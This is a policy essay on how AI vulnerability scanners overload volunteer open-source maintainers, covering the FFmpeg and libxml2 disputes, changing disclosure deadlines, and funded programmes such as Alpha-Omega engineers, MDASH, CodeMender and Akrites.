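Browsers, phones and streaming services encode and decode video with software from FFmpeg, a largely volunteer project. Google was finding flaws in FFmpeg, and the project's developers were fixing them, long before Google's AI bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, existed. Google (2014) describes several dozen rounds of fuzzing over two years and dates the first fix, by FFmpeg's maintainer, Michael Niedermayer, to January 2012.

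In August and September 2025, Google reported several of Big Sleep's findings to FFmpeg. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), most were of low or medium severity, and Google supplied no patches. One flaw was in the decoder for LucasArts Smush, a 1990s video format. The flaw affected the first 10 to 20 frames of a 1995 game, *Rebel Assault II*, according to *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* (Rudra, 2025).

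FFmpeg's developers fixed the flaw but complained on X. They called the report "CVE slop" and asked whether companies worth trillions of dollars should use AI to look for flaws in "people's hobby code" and then expect volunteers to fix them. TechSpot quotes another post, in which they said they took security extremely seriously but that "fixes are written by volunteers". PiunikaWeb sums up their demand with their own phrase, "just submit a patch". They also said this kind of pressure had driven away one of their best engineers.

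In an FAQ published before the dispute and still updated, Google Project Zero (2019) says that its researchers often suggest a patch and work with maintainers on difficult ones. FFmpeg complained that this had not happened. Google's supporters on X argued that so much software depends on FFmpeg that its developers have a duty to fix flaws, paid or not. They also argued that attackers with similar AI tools would soon have found the same flaws.

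"Slop" was the wrong word for a real flaw that the developers themselves thought worth fixing. The format's age is also a weaker excuse than it sounds, because FFmpeg can recognise a format from a file's contents. An attacker could therefore send a malicious Smush file to someone who has never heard of the game. The attack would work only if the victim's application includes that decoder, and many applications don't need it.

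But FFmpeg had the better case on who should do the work. Google uses FFmpeg in Chrome and YouTube, and it had publicised Big Sleep's results. A reader of Slashdot (2025) pointed out that if the deadline passed, Google might have to announce that most of its own software had a vulnerability it hadn't tried to fix. Google could have written the patch itself, perhaps with CodeMender, whose fixes other open source projects were already accepting.

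In April 2026 FFmpeg publicly thanked Anthropic, whose Mythos Preview model had found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes FFmpeg as saying "there are real patches they sent". When someone asked why it wasn't angry about sloppy AI contributions, FFmpeg answered that the patches seemed to be human-written. FFmpeg therefore seems to have objected much more to reports without fixes than to the use of AI to find flaws. But supplying a few good patches for one well-known project is much easier than supplying patches for thousands of findings.

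### libxml2's maintainer stops keeping secrets

A similar dispute had broken out months earlier over libxml2, a library that Apple, Google and Microsoft use to read XML, a text format for structured data. Nick Wellnhofer, its unpaid maintainer, was spending several hours a week on security reports. On 7 May 2025, a researcher from the security company Positive Technologies filed three more. Brockmeier (2025) recounts in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* that in one of them the researcher asked for a CVE number and a date for the patch, without offering a patch.

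The next day Wellnhofer announced that he would no longer accept embargoes, which keep a flaw secret while a project prepares a fix. He would make security reports public at once, like reports of any other bug, and fix the flaws when he had time. He called most of the secrecy "just theater" and accused the large companies of profiting from libxml2 without helping to improve it. He also stopped maintaining libxslt, a related library, and thought it was even less likely to find a new maintainer with Google's Project Zero "breathing down the necks of volunteers".

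Wellnhofer once funded his work through Chrome's bug bounty and other Google programmes. A $10,000 donation from Google paid for only about a year of maintenance, through 2022. The project had received about $11,000 in total.

Michael Catanzaro, who contributes to GNOME, the desktop project that hosts libxml2, worried that attackers would exploit flaws published without a fix. He agreed that wealthy companies should provide maintainers, and warned that without them flaws would still reach their deadlines unfixed. Wellnhofer wanted to let other people help with the fixes, and five flaws were public by mid-June (Coopersmith, 2025, *5 security issues disclosed in libxml2*).

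Deadlines had little effect at libxslt because it had no maintainer to meet them. *Security issues in libxslt*, a notice on GNOME's forum, asked for a new maintainer ahead of two deadlines in July and a third in August. Coopersmith (2025) reported that two of the three flaws were public by 11 July. Wellnhofer later left libxml2 as well. According to Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down*, a notice in libxml2's repository then called the project unmaintained and said it was "foolish" to use it on untrusted data.

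Brockmeier doesn't mention AI in connection with the May reports, so the complaint about unpaid security work doesn't depend on AI. AI makes the complaint more pressing by increasing the number of reports. The case also makes it hard to argue that only finders owe maintainers fixes or money. Apple and Microsoft didn't file these reports, but Wellnhofer blamed them as much as Google because they used his work.

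### What the finders can say in reply

The most obvious reply is that the finder didn't create the flaw. On this view, the faulty code has put users at risk since someone wrote it years ago, and the report only reveals work the project already had. This is true of the fix, although it is less convincing for trivial flaws that might never have harmed anyone. But the report does create the work of triage, because someone has to read it, even when it is a long report about a minor bug.

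Attackers can run the same tools, so if Google had left FFmpeg alone, someone with worse intentions could have searched it instead. When AWS announced its share of the grant, it said that attackers have "equal access to powerful AI models". Happe and colleagues describe a ransomware operation from July 2026 as the first on record that a language model carried out entirely by itself. In another case, someone used an open source agent to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Happe and colleagues also cite research suggesting that small models, which anyone can run privately, are becoming competitive at such attacks.

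There is better evidence that attackers can find new flaws this way than there is about how often they do. Happe and colleagues examined misuse reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in which attackers mainly used models to speed up familiar work and rarely for novel attacks. But AI companies see little of what people do with models on their own machines, and defenders can't safely wait for proof that novel attacks are common.

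Keeping quiet about flaws would be worse for users. Google's researchers spent over a decade reporting flaws without deadlines before they formed Project Zero. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came.

Charging finders is also hard to justify when other companies use the software for free. If only finders had to pay, a company could avoid paying by not looking for flaws, or by fixing its own copy and telling nobody. Even published fixes may not help maintainers much. In a comment on Brockmeier's article, a reader called comex compared Apple's public version of libxml2 with the original and found 448 kilobytes of differences. Many looked relevant to security, but most had no explanation, so an overworked maintainer would have had to work out which mattered.

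These replies make a convincing case for searching and reporting, but they don't show that a finder may stop there. If the reason for reporting a flaw is that attackers may find it too, users are safe only once they have a fix, and a report left unread for months doesn't protect them. By November, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The point about companies that use the software is a good reason to share the cost more widely, but Google and AWS are among those companies. AWS itself wrote that responsibility for patching "cannot and should not fall entirely on overwhelmed maintainers".

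### How deadlines sharpen the dispute

The usual limit on how long to wait for a fix before publishing a flaw is 90 days. OpenSSF, which helps manage the grant, sets the same maximum in its model policy for people who report flaws. Project Zero publishes a flaw after 90 days if there is no fix, but waits up to 14 more days if one is about to arrive. If maintainers fix the flaw in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can update.

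Google's figures are good evidence that projects usually meet these deadlines. Of 1,927 flaws reported between February 2015 and July 2025, 1,629 had a fix within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. Project Zero published 60, about 3%, without a fix. It also says that one software vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another began releasing security updates twice as often. But a vendor can move staff onto the problem to meet a deadline, while a volunteer can only give up more free time or, like Wellnhofer, leave.

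In July 2025 Google began announcing its reports of flaws within about a week of making them. Each announcement names the company or project, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, explained that many fixes reach users late because other companies must first build them into their own products, and that an early warning gives those companies time to prepare. The policy also covers Big Sleep. Willis accepted that it might bring "unwelcome noise and attention" to some vendors but thought the benefits outweighed this. Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the change (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*).

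The announcement made FFmpeg's deadline public. The policy is meant for projects like FFmpeg, because so many products include its code. Google did not change its position after the complaint, and Google Project Zero was still updating its public list in November 2026.

Willis was confident that the announcements would not help attackers, because they contain no technical details. AI agents make that less certain. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit, so embargoes protect users less than they used to. Madhavapeddy calls for faster patches and releases. A product's name is a very weak clue, especially for an obvious target such as FFmpeg, but a fix in a project's public code is a much better one, and an attacker's agent can study it before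 most users have the new version.

This also weakens Google's defence of publishing unfixed flaws. Project Zero argues that doing so makes little difference to attackers because such flaws are rare and turning a report into a reliable attack takes a lot of skilled work. But OpenAI's results with the Linux kernel in November 2026 suggest that AI is making that work much cheaper. Unfixed flaws may also stop being rare if companies send thousands of reports to projects that can't keep up.

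Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the usual 90-day disclosure deadline "may not hold up", given how many flaws language models find and how quickly. Their concern could justify a longer deadline, because maintainers with hundreds of reports need more time for each, or a shorter one, because users need fixes sooner if other people are likely to find the same flaws.

For flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before disclosure to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the old limit was based on the assumptions that a flaw could stay private for a long time and that two researchers would rarely find the same one. AI has made rediscovery more likely and may also help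 people write fixes. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, down from 30, Anthropic will bring in an outside coordinator.

Project Zero is also shortening its disclosure deadline, but more slowly. It will allow 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026).

Thirty days is tight even for a well-run project. curl took 29 days to release the fix for its worst flaw of 2026, even after bringing the release forward two weeks. A team that can finish five reports a week gets through about 64 in 90 days, 32 in 45 days and 21 in 30 days. If 50 reports of serious flaws arrived together, the team could meet every deadline under the old 90-day rule but fewer than half under the new 30-day rule.

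Anthropic offers some help along with the shorter deadlines. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic includes a candidate patch when its tools produce one, tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports, and may give maintainers another 14 days if they are making progress. It generally accepts their view of a flaw's severity, which also determines whether they get 30 days or 45. It is allowing an extra 30 days for serious flaws already past the old limit but not yet public, so it had evidently let some of its own deadlines pass. These are mostly aims rather than firm promises, and a candidate patch may be wrong, as the curl project found with several of Anthropic's.

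OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline, which gives maintainers more freedom to put off a report. A security engineer reviews each report, and OpenAI usually publishes a flaw only with the maintainer's consent, a stance it calls "intentionally developer-friendly". It keeps the right to publish if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if it can't reach the maintainer, or if it thinks the maintainer hasn't acted with enough diligence. The last exception could cover an exhausted volunteer. The policy doesn't promise patches or money.

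The case that finders owe maintainers fixes or money is therefore strongest when the finder is a large company that searches volunteers' code, uses that code in its own products and sets a date for publishing what it finds. Google met all three conditions with FFmpeg and owed the project at least a serious attempt at a patch. Shorter deadlines may well be right for users now that attackers can search for flaws so easily. But a company that gives volunteers 30 days instead of 90 should expect to do more of the work itself, because it is asking them to put its findings ahead of their other commitments.

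## What the grant and related programmes can do about the load

Outsiders can ease the load on maintainers by reducing the number of reports, reducing the work each report takes or adding working hours. The March grant and the programmes that followed it provide four kinds of relief, which affect false and true reports differently.

| Kind of relief | False reports | True reports |
|---|---|---|
| Checking findings before sending them | Fewer arrive | Each is easier to confirm, and fewer are duplicates |
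| Sorting reports after they arrive | Maintainers can close them sooner | Maintainers see duplicates together and serious flaws first |
| Supplying tested fixes | No effect | Less repair work, but more patches to review |
| Paying more people | More hours to refute them | More hours to fix flaws and release the fixes |

Checking reports before submission works only if the sender agrees to it, so it can catch false positives from organised searches but hardly affects hallucinated reports from strangers. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into curl's HackerOne page bypasses every reviewer at GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic. Sorting tools cover every report, whoever sent it, but the project has to set them up and trust them. Only extra people can help with all the work on both kinds of report, and they can do so only while the funding lasts.

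### How far $12.5 million goes

The grant would pay about 80 engineers for one year at $150,000 each. In the press release, Winser spoke of helping "hundreds of thousands of projects". Divided among 200,000 projects, the grant would come to about $60 each, which would buy less than an hour of an engineer's time.

Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI*, published with the announcement, sets a narrower target of helping at least 10,000 critical projects use advanced AI security tools before attackers can easily get them. Split evenly among 10,000 projects, the grant comes to $1,250 each, or about 17 hours of work. At Robinson's two to eight hours per report, that would cover triage of two to eight reports.

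The grant looks more adequate if Alpha-Omega concentrates it. Eighty engineers work about 160,000 hours a year, roughly four times the highest estimate for triaging everything Anthropic had reported to open source projects by November. So the grant could substantially help dozens of important projects for a year or two, but it can't support open source as a whole. It is one four-hundredth of the $5 billion that IBM and Red Hat put behind Lightwell, a project to secure the open source packages that Red Hat's business customers use (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*).

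In the press release, the Linux Foundation quotes Kroah-Hartman as saying that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem", and then that OpenSSF has the resources to help maintainers with triage. He seems to have meant that money only helps maintainers once it pays for people and working tools, though the remark is sometimes read as a criticism of the grant. Alpha-Omega has mostly spent the money on people and tools.

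### Engineers who work for a whole ecosystem

Alpha-Omega has responded mainly by paying for "security engineers in residence", who work for the foundation behind a programming language or other large project and help many maintainers at once. It was already doing this before the March 2026 grant. By its own account, Alpha-Omega spent over $7 million in 2025, more than the $5.8 million OpenSSF reported, and half of it went on security engineers at major foundations.

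The new programme started in May 2026 with six-month contracts, which Alpha-Omega has since renewed for another six months. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* reports 26 engineers in 11 ecosystems, including Rust, PHP, Node.js, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. At $150,000 each, 26 full-time engineers would cost $3.9 million for the year, just under a third of the grant. The actual cost could be lower because some work part-time.

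Alpha-Omega projects that the engineers will validate, triage or fix about 7,300 findings in six months. It extrapolated this from two-week surveys of the engineers and says the total is unaudited. That is about eleven findings a week for each engineer, which would take 22 to 86 hours at Robinson's rate. That workload is possible if most findings are quick to deal with, or if the count includes findings an engineer only partly handled.

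Maintainers, by contrast, are expected to make only about 380 requests for support in the same period. One request could cover many reports, but the gap suggests that most of the 7,300 findings come from the engineers' own scans rather than from reports maintainers had already received. The programme is therefore both helping with existing reports and looking for unreported flaws, which adds to the load before reducing it.

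The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports the programming languages Erlang and Elixir, has both saved maintainers work and created more of it. *Our self() Defense* (Janowski, 2026) reports that the foundation published one CVE in January and 80 in August. Its engineer had scanned 100 of the 1,000 most used packages, as well as the languages themselves. About a third of the findings became CVEs, a third were ordinary bugs and a third were dead ends, which the foundation discarded before they reached maintainers. The foundation also checks proposed fixes and sometimes writes them. But without the scan, many of those maintainers would have had no report to deal with that month.

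The foundation had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time staff for all this, which Janowski called "not enough". He was grateful for the grant but expected it to last only a few months, and urged companies that use Erlang to pay for the work. The renewal only postpones the end of the funding.

Drupal, a system for building websites, divided its grant among several part-time people who write fixes, review them or work on infrastructure. Farriss (2026), in *256 Advisories in Five Months*, counts 256 security advisories from June to October, compared with 250 in the previous two and a half years. The monthly number rose from about eight in early 2026 to 106 in October. Drupal credits the funded team with keeping its volunteer process moving, and volunteers alone probably could not have published thirteen times as many advisories a month.

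Each advisory also creates further work. *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall* (Jason, 2026) describes a proposal from the people who release Drupal's core software. They calculate that six advisories across seven supported versions could require up to 86 sets of changes, each of which someone may have to review and test. In November 2025, before the surge, a release with 39 sets missed its scheduled window. Six weeks into its AI security initiative, Drupal's team had already come to regard the capacity to review findings as the emerging constraint, according to TheDropTimes' *Drupal Association Reports First Six Weeks of AI Security Initiative*.

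Some of the money pays for help with reports that have already arrived. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which organises security audits, has six full-time researchers working through a backlog of about 450 reported issues, according to the fund's post on Alpha-Omega's blog. If each issue takes two to eight hours and no more come in, the team could triage the backlog in 4 to 15 weeks. This is probably the most direct relief the programme offers maintainers, because they don't have to deal with the issues the researchers close.

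OpenSSF's part in the grant is harder to trace. OpenSSF's *Apply Now* (2026) invites applications for twelve-week mentorships on nine security projects, starting in January 2027, and advertises a free course on finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. Either could eventually train more people to triage reports, but neither is clearly part of the grant, and mentors would first have to spend time helping newcomers learn.

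### Cheaper ways to sort reports

The engineers also build tools that other projects can reuse. According to a post on Alpha-Omega's website, Drupal's team wrote software that reads about 40,000 old emails to its security address, labels the type of flaw in each and flags duplicates. The software runs an openly available model on the team's own machines, so the confidential reports never leave those machines. A volunteer can quickly find out whether someone reported the same flaw three years ago.

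Jacob Finkelman, the engineer at the Rust Foundation, asks maintainers for something that takes even less effort, one sentence on what their project is and is not for. An AI scanner can read that sentence before it reports anything, and a maintainer can point to it when closing a report. This helps when a tool describes the code correctly but misjudges what the project guarantees. In the earlier example of the configuration file, a note that only administrators may edit it would be enough to close the report.

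It won't stop false reports from people who never read the documentation, and the curl scan in May produced three false positives about behaviour that curl had already documented. But it takes a few minutes and could reduce false reports from tools and people the project can't reach any other way.

### GitHub and Microsoft's MDASH pilot

The best figures on checking findings before sending them come from Codename MDASH, the pilot that Wolf and Cochran announced on 17 November 2026 under a title saying that maintainers need fixes rather than more bug reports. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the steps:

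1. A Microsoft security model scanned each project and produced the raw findings, thousands in all.
2. GitHub's security researchers removed the duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a fix.
4. They sent the project a private report with the suggested fix.

The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. They received 99 reports. By 15 November their maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws and released 14 of those fixes. The number of reports the maintainers accepted isn't public, but it must be at least 55 (56%). The other 44 could be waiting, rejected, or accepted but unfixed.

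That is a good result compared with Anthropic's dashboard, which showed that maintainers had fixed about one in eight reported flaws by early November. The comparison favours MDASH a little, since its six projects had already received money from a GitHub security fund and are likely to respond faster than 680 assorted ones. Even so, only one in seven of the flaws had a released fix, and users remain exposed until there is one.

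The manual checks took about two days per project. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding an ordinary security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports were much more efficient. At that rate, each project's 16 or 17 reports would have taken 8 to 17 hours to read. If the two days were one person's time, Microsoft's staff spent about as many hours checking reports as they could have saved the maintainers in reading them. The pilot mostly moved work from maintainers to paid researchers. That is still worth doing and is close to what FFmpeg's developers had asked of Google.

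Extending these checks to 10,000 projects, at two days each, would take 20,000 working days, or about 80 people working for a year. Alpha-Omega would have to spend the entire grant to check its target number of projects once, leaving nothing for fixes or for a second scan when better models come out.

A similar programme, OpenAI's work with Trail of Bits, has a larger total and a lower rate of fixes. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* sorts 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases by status. Projects had merged fixes for 466 of them (23%), and another 213 had a proposed fix awaiting a decision. The remaining 1,357 had neither, though some of these had been closed during triage. Trail of Bits engineers check every security issue by hand, as Microsoft's researchers did, so checking alone evidently doesn't get most bugs fixed. A Netty maintainer said of MDASH that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck,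 and that fixing them depends on how much time maintainers have.

### Patches for flaws found by fuzzing

Google tries to save some of that time by supplying the fix. Since July 2026, when OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in a project written in C or C++, it passes the crash and the surrounding code to CodeMender, which looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system then tests whether the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its other tests (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). If so, the patch goes to the maintainers with the bug report. Projects already in OSS-Fuzz get this automatically and can opt out.

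Combining OSS-Fuzz with CodeMender makes sense because OSS-Fuzz has almost no false positives. Each report includes an input that makes the program fail, so CodeMender rarely works on a flaw that doesn't exist, and the same input can test the repair. But the scheme covers only reports from OSS-Fuzz. It doesn't help a maintainer with forty messages from strangers, or address flaws that cause no crash, such as a missing permission check.

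Patches also need review, as Google acknowledges. Kilian and Ingram write that many maintainers have received AI-generated patches with "net-negative value" once they counted the time spent on triage and review. A patch can pass every test and still change behaviour that no test covers. One patch that Anthropic's scanner suggested to curl would have introduced a vulnerability.

Google doesn't send patches to projects that restrict AI-written code, and during the beta its engineers read each patch before it goes out. The engineers' review is the more valuable safeguard, but Google describes it as temporary. Google has not published how many patches maintainers accept, so it is too early to say whether the tests would be enough without the engineers. The FreeBSD Foundation, which also has Alpha-Omega funding, is more cautious. It uses AI to look for flaws but has people write every patch by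 hand.

### Free tools and access to models

Several funders also give maintainers free use of their products. In March 2026, OpenAI launched Codex for OSS, which offers free ChatGPT Pro and Plus accounts, automated code review and access to Codex Security. OpenAI reported that vLLM, a project for running language models, had already used it to find and fix flaws. OpenAI also said in the announcement that maintainers had complained of too many low-quality reports and had not asked for more.

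Codex Security is a tool for finding flaws, which makes it an odd response to that complaint. OpenAI says it reports fewer, more certain findings, and since June it can also check reports from elsewhere. Maintainers can therefore use it to help sort incoming reports. Scanning a whole project gives them a new list of findings, but a private list they can work through at their own pace is easier to handle than the same flaws reported by strangers with a 90-day deadline.

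Access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview took longer. The Linux Foundation had left Alpha-Omega to arrange it for open source projects. Stenberg signed a contract, but for weeks he heard only that there was a minor problem somewhere. In the end, he received a scan of curl that someone else had run.

Stenberg didn't mind the delay much, because he would not have had time to experiment with prompts anyway. Access to a model helps only maintainers who have time to use it, and those who most need help have the least time. The funded engineers can supply that time. Those working for PHP, Rust and other ecosystems share a scanning tool called Scrutineer, which runs several AI agents in isolated containers. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) says the tool makes it easier to involve people who have access to models that others can't use.

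Anthropic's OSS Scanner has since made access simpler. It is free and is meant to help maintainers find flaws and decide which to fix first, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*. But Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, points out that no person reviews its reports before they go to the project. Unlike MDASH, the scanner leaves the checking to the maintainers, which is why it delivers results sooner.

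Projects have to opt in, which answers part of the objection that free tools only produce more findings. A project that asks for a scan wants the findings, but it can't know beforehand how much work they will create. Even curl put off Anthropic's latest batch until after its December release. A project with fewer people would probably find MDASH's slower method easier to manage.

### Akrites and the other coalitions

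No single finder can solve the problem of duplicate reports. Poireault reports that in May 2026 Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same tools kept reporting the same flaws.

On 25 June the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites to coordinate this work, with initial funding from Alpha-Omega. Its nineteen founding members include all the March funders as well as banks, telecoms companies and security firms. Members share one incident response team and one disclosure process, so a maintainer should get one report with a proposed fix when several companies might otherwise each have sent their own. Fixes go back to the original project "on maintainers' terms".

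Akrites also promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that nobody maintains, which none of the other programmes offers. The library libxslt would have been a good candidate when it lost its maintainer in 2025. This is also the most demanding promise, since looking after an abandoned library can take years.

Varun Badhwar, chief executive of Endor Labs, a security company and founding member, said in the launch announcement that fewer than 5% of the thousands of validated flaws found in recent months had been fixed. His company sells products in this market and he gave no source, but the figure is close to the 6% on Anthropic's dashboard in May.

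Akrites can merge only its members' reports, and most of the researchers who write to curl are not members, nor are students using chatbots. It also has competitors. Poireault counts five such projects and coalitions announced within about two months, and the US government started its own clearinghouse in July. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies led by the security firm Chainguard, likewise removes duplicates and sends reports in batches. By late June it had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

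Chainguard belongs to Akrites too, so the two may well cooperate. If they don't, a maintainer could receive reports of the same flaw from two or three clearinghouses, even though each had removed its own duplicates.

### Whether maintainers have less to do

No independent study has yet shown that any of these programmes reduced maintainers' workload. The available figures come from the organisations that manage or receive the funding, and they cover advisories, findings and patches. Those counts rise when a team copes better, but also when more flaws are reported.

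Measures of the load were still rising months after the grant. OpenSSL's security team told Poireault in August that it was getting about 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from around nine. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers who have just received their first private report, cites 88,601 CVEs published across all software by 29 October, 125% more than by the same date in 2025. The programmes may still have helped, because the same reports might have waited longer without them. To find out, someone would need to compare how long reports wait, and how many hours maintainers spend on them, in similar projects with and without help.

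Alpha-Omega may soon collect some of that evidence. It says projects that receive its new seasonal grants must publish monthly reports and describe their security at the start and end of the funding. If those reports include the size of the backlog, they would be far more informative than a count of advisories.

There is weak evidence that paying people to work on security speeds up fixes. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open source projects. Where someone had a dedicated role for AI threats, 43% said their teams fixed most alerts right away, compared with 23% elsewhere. The report cautions that this is only a correlation, and teams that can afford such a role probably differ in other ways. Respondents' main reason for delaying a fix was fear of breaking something (28%),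 ahead of lack of time (22%), so extra staff would remove only some of the delay.

The programmes also miss some of the projects under the most pressure. Alpha-Omega's engineers work under contract to an organisation that represents an ecosystem, but curl has no such organisation. It has no corporate owner or umbrella foundation. Stenberg values this independence but says it leaves the project "a little under-powered". The outside help curl got in 2026 was largely scans and reviews, which improved the software but added to the team's workload.

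The researchers with the backlog of 450 issues are supposed to look after projects with too little support, so they could in principle help one like curl. But in May Stenberg wrote that he expected nothing significant to change and that curl would "ride out this storm" by itself. He wanted more of the companies that use curl to buy support contracts, so that the project could pay more developers.
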